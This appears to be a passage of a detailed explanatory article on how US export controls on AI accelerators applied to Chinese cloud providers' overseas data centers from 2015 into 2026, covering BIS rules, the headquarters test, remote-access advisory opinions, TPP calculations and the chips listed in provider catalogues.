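# Overseas data centers of Chinese cloud providers and US controls on AI chips

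## Cloud regions, AI accelerators and the US export rules

Chinese cloud providers sell computing from data centers both inside and outside China. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent run facilities under their own names in Southeast Asia, the Gulf states and elsewhere, and ByteDance, which created TikTok, rents large amounts of computing abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the supply to China of the chips that train and run advanced AI models. How far these restrictions apply to Chinese companies at data centers in countries such as Malaysia or Saudi Arabia has changed several times. It has depended on who owned the chips, which country they were in, where the owner's parent company had its headquarters and, from November 2026, who was using the chips over a network.

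### Regions, buildings and servers

A cloud provider sells the use of its computers over the internet and groups its data centers into cloud regions. Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and zones* defines a region as a geographic area that contains its data centers, and names each one after its city. Microsoft's *What are Azure regions?* similarly defines a region as a set of physical facilities, made up of data centers and the networks that serve them. A customer picks a region when buying a server or a database and cannot change it afterwards. Customers usually pick the region nearest their own users to reduce delay.

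A region is a unit in which cloud providers sell their services, and its name doesn't show who owns the buildings and servers. A provider can put up its own building and fill it with its own servers. It can also use colocation, installing its servers in a building where another company supplies the space, power and cooling. Or it can own neither and rent computing time on another company's servers.

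In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tan (2026) expects Chinese customers to use much of the new computing capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years. Renting for that long gives a customer most of the benefits of ownership, except possession of the chips.

For a long time, though, the application of export law depended on who possessed the chips. The controls cover the chips and the servers that contain them, so a landlord who provides only floor space and electricity is not supplying a controlled item. The Chinese company itself receives the chips in colocation, whereas someone else receives them in a rental.

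### Accelerators and what they run

An accelerator is a chip built for the calculations of AI, which consist mostly of multiplying and adding very large arrays of numbers. The best known are the graphics processing units, or GPUs, of the US company Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, uses a wider definition. Its October 2023 rule also includes tensor processing units, neural processors, programmable logic devices and chips designed for a single application (BIS, 2023). Most servers in an ordinary cloud region hold none of these. They run websites, databases and payment systems on general-purpose processors, so the fact that a Chinese provider has a region in some city is no evidence that the region contains accelerators.

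An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training produces the weights by repeatedly running enormous amounts of text or other data through the model, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights. Training a leading model occupies thousands of linked accelerators for weeks or months. Inference uses the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. A single answer takes little computing, but a service with millions of users needs a great deal of it all day.

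The weights are a file that, with the right software, is enough to run the model. The file's size determines the minimum hardware. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator announced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory and comes in servers of four or eight. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so holding it requires at least 13 H100s, or in practice two eight-chip servers. Serving many customers, or running thousands of copies of the model at once, multiplies the number of chips needed. In 2023, BIS wrote that China seeks advanced chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models with military value.

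### How the export rules work

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods, software and technology, including many with possible military uses. According to BIS's *Part 734*, the EAR apply to everything inside the United States and to US-origin items wherever they are. They also apply to a foreign-made product if controlled US components make up more than 25 percent of its value for most destinations, or more than 10 percent for a few such as Iran and North Korea. Finally, they apply to certain foreign-made "direct products" of specified US technology or software.

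The direct-product provision matters most for accelerators, because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them manufactured mainly in Taiwan. A chip can go from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data center without entering the United States and still fall under the EAR. BIS extended the advanced-computing version of this provision in stages until it covered every destination. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide scope in November 2026 even as it withdrew most of the rule that had introduced it.

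Coming under the EAR does not in itself mean that a transaction needs a license. Another part of the regulations has to impose that requirement, and it does so for particular kinds of movement:

- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, as BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines it. Sending a server from California to Singapore is one.
- A reexport, in BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as the same server going on from Singapore to Malaysia.
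- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. If the Malaysian owner sells the server to a neighbor, that is a transfer.

Renting out computing time fits none of these descriptions, since the chip stays where it is and keeps the same owner. BIS took that view in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center could therefore lawfully sell the use of a chip to a customer who would have needed a license to receive the chip itself. This was the case until November 19, 2026, when BIS began to require a license for chips going to data centers that provide large amounts of computing to firms headquartered in China.

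When a license is required, the outcome depends heavily on whether BIS's announced policy is to presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case. Under the 2023 rule, BIS presumed denial for accelerators bound for China. In January 2026 it moved to case-by-case review for chips below a certain speed, including Nvidia's H200, under conditions listed in the Federal Register (2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume that US customers received. An independent laboratory had to test each shipment, and the recipient had to screen its customers to prevent unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A license could therefore regulate remote access to a particular shipment of chips, even though the general rules did not restrict such access at the time.

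#### Country groups and the Entity List

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups and uses them to set license requirements. The relevant groups here are D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* lists China in D:5. The EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China. Macau is outside D:5, so the chip rules repeatedly use the phrase "Country Group D:5 or Macau".

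The 2023 rule required a license for accelerators going to nearly all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Vietnam. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand are in no D group, and until November 2026 BIS did not enforce any destination-based license requirement for accelerators going to those four countries. Whether a license was required could still depend on the buyer, because the 2023 rule also added a headquarters test for companies whose ultimate parent is in China.

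The Entity List names organizations that BIS considers involved, or likely to become involved, in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, and suppliers typically need a license to send them goods subject to the EAR, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Control Reforms and China*. Huawei has been on the list since May 2019. A listing applies even in countries where suppliers could otherwise send the same chip without a license.

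Subsidiaries are a weak point of the list. In September 2025 BIS extended it to any company at least half owned by listed companies, but then suspended the change from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026 (BIS, 2025). During the suspension, as before the change, the list covered a separately incorporated subsidiary only if BIS had named it.

### Measuring a chip

The rules need a number that separates an accelerator from a lesser chip, and since 2023 that number has been total processing performance, or TPP. BIS defines it as

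TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for one particular calculation: multiply two numbers and add a third. The 2 is there because manufacturers count that calculation as two operations. In practice "2 × MacTOPS" is simply the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, and nobody should double it again.

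The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip can usually handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but less precisely, so a raw count of operations would depend on which format the manufacturer advertised. Multiplying by the bit length largely removes that effect. If different formats still give different results, the rules use the highest.

One trap remains, and the H100 illustrates it. Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the chip. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips part of the arithmetic when the model's weights contain zeros in a regular pattern, and which Nvidia credits with doubling the speed of the standard operations. The Nvidia data sheet adds in a footnote that the specifications are half as high without it. BIS counts only the "dense" figure, in which the chip does all the arithmetic:

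3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second

1,979 × 8 bits = a TPP of 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same result. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion operations with sparsity. Half of that is 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 is 15,832.

The main threshold in the 2023 rule is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under the strictest control if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) is 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a manufacturer could sell the same capability as several smaller chips. A further tier covers some chips between these limits if they are for data centers.

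The relevant figure for a whole facility is aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. The 12 million threshold in the November 2026 rule corresponds to roughly 758 H100s. Analysts often express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power.

TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance. It leaves out memory, which often determines how well a chip performs at inference. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but considerably more memory, and it runs large models faster. Two data centers with equal aggregate TPP can therefore differ a lot in how many users they can serve.

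### The operators and their three routes

Alibaba Cloud, the largest cloud company in China, belongs to Alibaba Group of Hangzhou and runs its international business from Singapore. Huawei Cloud is a division of the Shenzhen telecommunications company Huawei, which also designs the Ascend accelerators. Tencent Cloud is part of Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat. ByteDance, based in Beijing, needs computing abroad mostly for its own applications and models, but it also sells cloud services. Smaller firms, such as the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, also take part.

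Any of these companies can have advanced computing outside China in three ways.

A Chinese cloud provider can buy US-designed accelerators and install them in its own building or in colocation space. This gives it the most control over the machines, but also makes it the recipient of a controlled item. This is therefore the route to which the country groups, the headquarters test and the Entity List all apply directly.

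A Chinese company can **rent US-designed chips from a non-Chinese owner**, which imports the chips and lets the company use them over the network. Tan cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech has used about 2,300 chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's, in a data center in Indonesia. In May 2026, Tan described such rentals as "perfectly legal", even when the data center is in the United States.

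Chinese cloud providers could install Chinese-made chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend, in their overseas data centers. This would avoid dependence on Nvidia, although BIS also claims authority over some Chinese-designed chips through the direct-product provision. A more immediate obstacle is the severe shortage that Tan reports of Chinese accelerators available for export.

One region can combine all of these arrangements. A provider might run its ordinary servers in a colocation hall and rent accelerators in another building nearby, while its customers see a single list of products. Announcements of new regions are therefore poor evidence of which chips a provider has. Contracts, customs records and reports about particular data centers are better evidence.

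### Why the location of chips matters for AI security

US officials designed the chip controls to limit China's computing power, but the controls also affect what someone could do with a stolen model. Copying a model's weights takes little equipment, and export law is not well suited to preventing it. In January 2025 BIS placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under control as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. It never enforced the rule, and it removed the entry for weights in November 2026, Morrison Foerster reports. Whoever holds a copied model still needs accelerators to run it, from a few servers for occasional use to thousands of chips for serving a large population or running many copies at once. Limiting the accelerators that Chinese companies can install or rent abroad therefore partly limits where a stolen model could run at scale,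 though it could still run on accelerators inside China. It might also run on rented machines without their owner's knowledge. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, although they have the technical means to do so.

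## 2015 to October 2023: overseas regions under controls based on destination

Chinese cloud providers opened data centers abroad years before the October 2022 US rule restricting AI chip exports. Alibaba opened its first in March 2015, and Tencent and Huawei had foreign regions by the end of 2018. The providers built these regions mainly for Chinese companies expanding overseas and for local businesses that wanted their data nearby. The 2022 rule controlled chips by destination country, so with few exceptions a Chinese company could still buy chips for a data center in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur that it could not buy for one in China.

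### The first regions abroad

Alibaba's cloud business, then named Aliyun, opened its first US data center in Silicon Valley on March 4, 2015. In *Alibaba Opens Its First U.S. Cloud Data Center*, published on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, Aliyun vice president Sicheng Yu said that China made up 5 percent of the world cloud market, which left plenty of room to grow elsewhere, and that the company was "just testing the water". It offered virtual servers, databases and a service for spreading website traffic across machines. Fortune's *Now Alibaba is moving in on cloud hosting in Silicon Valley* (2015) says Alibaba meant to begin with Chinese retail, internet and gaming firms with US operations.

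Singapore came next, in September 2015, and became the headquarters for the overseas business. Alibaba's *Aliyun to Open Singapore Cloud Data Center* (2015) attributes the choice to ease of doing business, good telecommunications links and record foreign investment in Southeast Asia. Chinese businesses investing in the region were again "a key focus".

In November 2016 Alibaba (2016) announced four more locations: Frankfurt, Sydney, Dubai and Japan. These brought its network to 14 locations, including those in China. Alibaba installed its Frankfurt cloud in Vodafone's data center, and SB Cloud, a joint venture with SoftBank, operated the Japanese location.

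The Kuala Lumpur region opened on October 30, 2017. Alibaba (2017) said it would suit customers who needed fast connections or had to keep their data in Malaysia, and would give small firms cheap computing for cross-border trade. Companies in Singapore, Hong Kong and Thailand could use it as a backup site. Alibaba listed machine learning among the services but did not mention accelerators in the announcement.

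Alibaba Cloud opened a data center in Jakarta on March 15, 2018 (Alibaba Cloud, 2018), and a second Indonesian one ten months later. There is some evidence that these data centers had accelerators. In a partner announcement, the US data-storage company NetApp (2019) listed "GPU processing" among their services and said they also helped customers comply with Indonesian rules on electronic systems. The announcement does not name a chip or give a quantity, and GPUs are also used for graphics, so it shows only that Alibaba had some GPUs in Indonesia by August 2019.

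Tencent opened its first data center outside mainland China in Hong Kong in 2014, then added Singapore and Toronto. In April 2017 it opened one in Silicon Valley and promised four more that year, in Frankfurt, Mumbai, Seoul and Moscow (Tencent, 2017). It wanted to serve Chinese companies going overseas and foreign companies expanding into China, particularly in games, online finance and video. The Mumbai center opened late, in March 2018, together with new centers in Virginia, Silicon Valley and Hong Kong (Caixin Global, *Tencent’s New Cloud Centers Float Into U.S., Hong Kong, India*, 2018). In June 2021 Tencent added data centers in Bangkok, Frankfurt, Hong Kong and Tokyo, and said it had 27 regions worldwide (Tencent, 2021).

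Huawei Cloud added regions in Hong Kong, Russia, Thailand and South Africa during 2018. On February 20, 2019, it opened one in Singapore, which it planned to make one of its largest outside China, serving local customers and "Chinese-funded enterprises" (Huawei, 2019). Huawei said the Singapore services would run on chips and servers it had developed itself. Using its own hardware became more important when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. According to Huawei Cloud, it opened a region in Chile that August.

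Before the 2022 rule, Chinese cloud providers already had foreign subsidiaries, owned or rented buildings, network links to China and staff. A data center opened in 2017 could not have been a response to that rule, but a provider that wanted accelerators outside China could build on its existing operations.

### Computing as a service: the opinions of 2009 and 2014

BIS decided that renting out computing time was not an export long before anyone was renting accelerators to train large AI models.

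In October 2008 a company asked whether supplying computing capacity over the internet fell under the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied on January 13, 2009 that it did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The customer sends data to the provider's machines, which process it and return the results.

Because the service was outside the EAR, a provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. If the customer sent its results to another country, the provider was not the exporter, because the main benefit went to the customer.

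The opinion had limits. A provider that sent the customer controlled software, or unpublished technical instructions for using the system, was still exporting those items. US persons also needed a license to provide any service, including computing, that they knew would directly assist missile development in a Country Group D:4 country such as China, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability that the service would do so. But the company had told BIS that providers cannot see which application a customer is running, so they would seldom have known enough for this restriction to apply.

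BIS also considered a license exception that let companies export certain computers without an individual license but barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even over a network. It concluded that the bar still applied at a cloud provider if it was possible to tell which machine a person was using, but not if the software spread jobs over a changing pool of machines. So in 2009 the regulations already restricted remote access as a condition of exporting the computer. BIS used the same approach for AI chips in 2026.

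Some export lawyers doubted BIS's first opinion on cloud computing. When BIS issued another about two years later, Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) described it as odd that, under the first opinion, only the customer and never the provider could be the exporter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) was about software. A company wanted to let customers use programs on its servers without downloading them. It asked whether foreign governments could use encryption software this way if sending them a copy would have required a license. The bureau answered that they could. The foreign user sends data to the server and receives processed data back, but does not receive the software.

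BIS then went further and allowed a provider to send the encryption software, under a license exception, to a non-government recipient in most foreign countries to set up such a service there. It did not treat a foreign government's later use of the software over the network as a reexport. After October 2022, a foreign data center was in the same position when a company in Shanghai used its A100 chips over the network.

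DeButts (2014), summarizing the opinions for other lawyers, counted this as the third on cloud services and thought it completed BIS's guidance on the subject. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 are letters replying to individual questions, and in the earlier one BIS warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. BIS nevertheless kept to the reasoning until November 2026. It then narrowed its position without entirely overturning it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

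### The October 2022 rule

The advisory opinions settled who could use a chip over a network. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that governed who could buy one. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added an entry for advanced chips, 3A090, to the control list and another for computers that contain them. Both controls took effect on October 21.

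A chip fell under 3A090 if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and reached 4,800 on essentially the measure that BIS later named TPP.

The rule doesn't mention the A100, the accelerator that Nvidia introduced in 2020, but the chip was just inside both limits. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity:

312 × 16 = 4,992

Its transfer rate is exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 was well above both limits.

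Since a chip had to meet both conditions, lowering either number was enough to avoid the control. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 that computed at the same speed but transferred data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The slower links mattered most for training a large model across many chips, which have to exchange results constantly.

#### Why the rule did not reach subsidiaries

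BIS required a license for 3A090 chips going "to or within" China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. For other destinations, 3A090 carried only an anti-terrorism control, which affected Iran, Syria and North Korea. The chip's classification therefore did not require a license for a shipment of A100s from California to Singapore, even if the buyer's parent company was in China.

BIS limited its control over foreign-made chips in the same way. Under the new direct-product provision, a chip made in Taiwan came under the EAR only if the seller knew that it was going to China or into equipment bound for China. The provision did not apply if the seller knew only that the chip was going to a data center in Malaysia.

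The rule's restriction on supercomputers also depended on location. BIS required a license for various chips and computers destined for a supercomputer that reached at least 100 petaflops (100 thousand trillion operations per second) in double precision and fitted into 41,600 cubic feet. It takes about 5,100 A100s to reach that speed. The restriction applied only if the supercomputer was in China or on its way there, so a Chinese company could assemble an equally large one in Malaysia.

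BIS's October 2022 rule did not apply a headquarters test to buyers of finished accelerators, although it used such tests elsewhere. One provision concerned chip-production technology developed by companies headquartered in China. A temporary license for manufacturers working in China was not available to companies headquartered there or in certain other countries.

The Entity List was the main exception. The rule tightened controls on supply to 28 Chinese organizations already on the list, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek and several national supercomputing centers. Sales of foreign-made chips covered by the new provision needed a license if one of these organizations was a party, even outside China. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were not among the 28.

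The table shows how these rules applied in early 2023 to a Malaysian subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese cloud provider, assuming no weapons or military use.

| What the subsidiary does | US license needed? |
|---|---|
| Buys A100s for its own data center in Malaysia | No |
| Lets its parent's engineers in China use them over the network | No |
| Rents them to customers in China over the network | No |
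| Ships them to a data center in Shenzhen | Yes |
| Sells them to Huawei in Malaysia | Yes |

### Lawful purchases and documented ones

According to a Reuters report that The Japan Times (2023) published on October 13, 2023, the first round of controls had left overseas subsidiaries with "unfettered access" to the restricted chips, which could easily be smuggled into China or used remotely from there. Smuggling was already illegal, since moving a chip from Malaysia to China without a license broke the 2022 rule, but remote use was legal.

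"Unfettered access" describes what the law permitted and does not show that any particular subsidiary bought chips. Neither that report nor the companies' own announcements identify a purchase of A100s or H100s by an overseas subsidiary in the year after October 2022. The GPUs in Indonesia date from 2019 or earlier, before the A100 existed.

The lack of reported purchases is weak evidence that the companies bought nothing. Sales in Singapore did not require a license, so BIS received no applications that it could count or later publish. Cloud providers also rarely announce which chips they have bought. The companies had a reason to buy abroad because the H100 and the full A100 were available there but not in China.

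The A800 gave Chinese companies most of the A100's capability in China, so a company that already ran large data centers there may have preferred to add chips to them, close to its engineers and data. How much the providers used the overseas route in this first year is unknown.

### The decision to include overseas subsidiaries

BIS issued the October 2022 rule as an interim one, leaving it open to revision, and asked the public whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted for the chips. Responding to the comments a year later, BIS said it had acted before consulting widely because a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to stockpile. It had expected to have to correct some unintended effects afterwards.

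By October 2023 US officials regarded the subsidiaries as a gap in the controls. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the administration was considering closing it, and one said the measure could be part of an update due within days. On October 16 a senior official told reporters that the new rules were "really focused" on closing loopholes, Export Compliance Daily reported. The update came out that month and took effect on November 17, 2023. It added the headquarters test, which required a license for chips going to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS did not extend the requirement to Chinese customers who rented computing time from someone else.

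## October 2023 to May 2025: controls based on the buyer's headquarters

The headquarters test limited which chips Chinese companies could buy for their data centers abroad, but it did not limit which chips they could rent there. In the eighteen months after the test took effect, the US government restricted one other important chip, Nvidia's H20, and issued a much broader rule that it never enforced.

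### How the headquarters test worked

In the October 2023 rule, BIS cited "credible open source reporting" that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centers outside China. It did not name the companies or the reports. BIS was concerned that companies would set up servers abroad and "continue to train their AI models" there.

The test is in section 744.23(a)(3)(i) of the EAR. A supplier needed a license if:

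- the item was an advanced chip (control-list entry 3A090), a computer containing such chips (4A090) or one of several related products with the same performance;
- the supplier knew it was for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country; and
- the destination was a country where BIS did not already require a license from every buyer.

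The last condition only avoids overlap, because the same rule already required a license for every buyer in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. BIS presumed approval there for most buyers and denial for those headquartered in China. Countries that also appear in group A:5 or A:6, which are lists of US allies and partners, were exempt from the requirement for all buyers, but the headquarters test still applied in them. A Chinese cloud provider therefore faced a license requirement and a presumption of denial in Frankfurt and Tokyo as well as in Kuala Lumpur.

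The BIS regulation gives "a PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider" as its example of a covered buyer.

The test depends on where a company is headquartered, not where it is incorporated. This matters for Alibaba and Tencent, whose parent companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run from Hangzhou and Shenzhen. BIS did not define "headquartered", but it asked for public comments on a definition and on whether suppliers could get the information needed to apply one. A supplier could easily classify Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, but it was harder to classify a new company with an unclear owner.

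The headquarters test also appears not to have covered sales within the United States, because a sale from a US distributor to a data center in Virginia is not an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. Alibaba and Tencent both had cloud regions in the United States.

#### Which chips needed a license

In 2023 BIS dropped the 2022 rule's condition on data transfer speed because it had learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training as controlled ones. This change extended the controls to the A800 and its H100-based counterpart, the H800.

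The new thresholds used TPP and performance density:

| Tier | A chip is covered if it has |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of at least 4,800; or TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt if the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed them for data centers, which spared most gaming cards.

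An exception called Notified Advanced Computing let suppliers ship lower-tier (3A090.b) chips to Chinese-headquartered buyers without an individual license, provided that they notified BIS 25 days before a shipment to China and BIS did not object. Data-center chips in the upper tier were not eligible.

BIS expected its changes to the license requirements to produce only about 200 applications a year. A Chinese company's supplier had little reason to apply, because its application would face a presumption of denial.

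### One order, two outcomes

Suppose that in January 2024 Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary orders 1,000 H100s for Alibaba's own Singapore region.

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it is in the upper tier. It is probably made in Taiwan, but it is still covered because BIS had also extended the direct-product provision to foreign-made chips going to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, whether as purchaser, intermediary or final user. Singapore is in no D group, so the destination alone doesn't trigger a license requirement, but the headquarters test does because the ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. The supplier has to apply for a license, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

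If a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent orders the same 1,000 chips, it needs no license. It can install them in its own hall across the road and sell Alibaba exclusive use of them for five years. Under the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014, this is a service rather than an export. Alibaba can therefore train the same model on the same number of H100s, perhaps at a higher price.

If Alibaba takes the servers into its own data hall, the chips have a new holder. The move is then an in-country transfer to a Chinese-headquartered company, which needs a license. A sale to a Singaporean buyer that is only a front for Alibaba also needs one, and a supplier who knows the chips are for Alibaba can't rely on the name on the invoice.

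BIS did not read its rule as covering the rental. In the same document, it asked what "additional regulations" might be needed for customers who develop large AI models on a cloud provider's machines, and how a provider could tell that a customer was doing so. It would have had little need to ask if the new test already covered those customers. The wording does allow a broader reading, because the rule applies to chips destined "for an entity" headquartered in China, and chips bought to fill an Alibaba contract are arguably for Alibaba.

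This undermined BIS's stated goal of stopping Chinese companies from training their models abroad, because a company can train a model just as well on rented H100s as on its own.

### What Chinese providers could still install

Accelerators that a subsidiary had bought before the rule took effect could stay where they were, because the license requirement applied only to shipments and transfers. Moving a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Singapore would have been a reexport and required a license. Nobody has published a count of these older chips.

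Providers could also buy new chips below the thresholds, and the H20 was the most important. Nvidia designed it to comply with the earlier curbs, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) notes. Nvidia rates it at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

148 × 16 = a TPP of 2,368

That is just under 2,400, and the density, about 2.9, is under 3.2, so the chip fell outside both tiers.

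The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, which makes it a poor choice for training a large model from scratch. It is better suited to inference because it has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster (4 terabytes per second against 3.35). A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on 11 H20s but needs 13 H100s. Until April 2025, a Chinese provider could lawfully buy any number of H20s for a cloud region in Singapore or Shanghai.

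#### The April 2025 letters

The government ended this without publishing a rule. BIS can tell an individual company by letter that a particular product needs a license, and it did so with Nvidia in April 2025. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a filing that the government informed it of the requirement on April 9 and said on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely. It covered exports of the H20 to China and other D:5 countries, and to companies headquartered there or with an ultimate parent there. The letter applied the headquarters test to a chip that the 2023 thresholds did not cover, so Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary lost access to new H20s at the same time as its parent.

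The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. TPP measures neither type of bandwidth. According to Nvidia, the government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a supercomputer in China.

Nvidia said it would take $5.5 billion in charges, a sign of how many H20s it had expected to sell. The Commerce Department confirmed that the restrictions also applied to AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips, according to Nellis and Freifeld's Reuters report, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Providers could keep running H20s they had already installed abroad.

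### What the product catalogues show

If the headquarters test worked, Chinese providers' own regions abroad should mostly offer older or weaker chips. Their product documentation gives a partial check.

Tencent Cloud's *Computing Instance*, last updated in February 2026, lists its GPU servers by chip and region. It lists the A100 only in Guangzhou, Shanghai, Nanjing and Beijing. The only chips it names outside mainland China are the V100, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, the T4 from 2018 and the older P40. In August 2024, Tencent Cloud's *Instance Regions* listed H800s, A800s and A100s in the linked clusters that Tencent sells for large-scale training, all in mainland China.

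Alibaba is less specific about where it offers servers with Nvidia's L20. Alibaba Cloud's *GPU accelerated compute optimized instance families* lists them in "select regions", including some outside the mainland, but customers have to ask a sales representative which ones. Alibaba also sells servers with the A10, a 2021 chip. Cloud Mercato's price-comparison page *ecs.gn7i-c32g1.8xlarge by Alibaba Cloud* lists one in Singapore, Bangkok and Hong Kong at 27 to 41 percent above the mainland price.

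The two companies' published speeds are enough to calculate the TPP of every chip in the table except the A100, whose figure comes from Nvidia's 16-bit speed. The densities below use Nvidia's published chip areas.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Offered outside mainland China | License needed under the 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | 1,040 | not needed | Tencent Cloud: ten regions, including Singapore, Jakarta and São Paulo | No |
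| V100 | 2,000 | 2.5 | Tencent Cloud: Singapore, Bangkok, Seoul, Tokyo, Frankfurt, Silicon Valley | No |
| A10 | 2,000 | 3.18 | Cloud Mercato, for Alibaba: Singapore, Bangkok, Hong Kong | No |
| L20 | about 1,900 | 3.1 | Alibaba Cloud: regions not named | No |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Tencent Cloud: none | Yes |

Every chip that the companies name outside the mainland is below the thresholds, though the A10 and L20 are only narrowly below. Tencent's most powerful named chips are in China, where it could lawfully buy A800s and H800s until the 2023 rule. This suggests that Tencent did not buy A100s for its public regions abroad during the year when subsidiaries could freely do so, or at least that it no longer sells those chips there under their own name.

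#### Products without a chip name

The companies don't name the chips in some of their most capable products. Alibaba's gn8v server has GPUs with 96 gigabytes of memory, a memory speed of 4 terabytes per second and links of 900 gigabytes per second, all of which match the H20. Alibaba lists their 32-bit speed as 39.5 trillion operations per second, which is much closer to the H20's 44 trillion than to the H100's 67 trillion. The chip is very probably an H20. Alibaba Cloud says the server is available in some regions outside mainland China. Until the April 2025 letters, a subsidiary could have bought H20s for such servers without a license.

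The chip in Tencent's PNV6s server is harder to identify. Tencent Cloud offers the server by invitation in Hong Kong, Singapore, Frankfurt and Tokyo, and describes the chip only as an "NVIDIA GPU" with 141 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia has made two chips that fit this description, the H200 and a later version of the H20, and the H200 has more than six times the TPP. Tencent sells a nearly identical server with 96 gigabytes in mainland China, which is weak evidence that the chip is the H20.

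Even identifying the chip with certainty would not show whether Tencent had broken a rule. A subsidiary could have legally bought the H20 version without a license before April 2025. Tencent could also have rented either chip from a non-Chinese owner and resold access to it under its own product name, or a supplier could have obtained a license. The product page would look the same if a subsidiary had violated the rules by buying an H200 for its own data center without a license.

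*GPU families supported by ACS*, a page for Alibaba Cloud's container service, lists two products with 141 gigabytes of memory per GPU under the code names GU8TEF and L20X. The page does not identify either chip or include where customers can use it.

#### Clusters of unknown size

Lingjun, Alibaba's service for large linked clusters, is the relevant product for training. Alibaba Cloud's *Intelligent Computing Lingjun Overview* lists nine regions outside mainland China, including Singapore, Johor, Kuala Lumpur, Dubai and Frankfurt. It describes networks for up to 100,000 accelerators, but that is a design limit and does not show how many Alibaba has installed in Johor.

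A March 2026 page for Alibaba Cloud's AI development platform lists Singapore as the only Lingjun location outside the mainland. Both lists may be correct, since the platform may offer Lingjun in fewer places than Alibaba sells it directly. But the platform's page is not very reliable. It lists Frankfurt as a region for one training service and then says further down that the service isn't available there.

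*Alibaba Cloud*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, looked at the service from the customer's side and reported that H100s and the newer B200s were not readily available for testing in most of Alibaba's public regions.

A catalogue entry is fairly good evidence that a provider can supply some quantity of a product, but it doesn't show how many chips there are, who owns them or when they arrived. A missing entry is weaker evidence that the provider has none, because providers don't have to advertise accelerators they keep for their own models or for one large customer. The catalogues are consistent with the view that the headquarters test kept the best chips out of Chinese providers' ordinary public regions, but they don't rule out large private clusters.

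### The proposal to identify cloud customers

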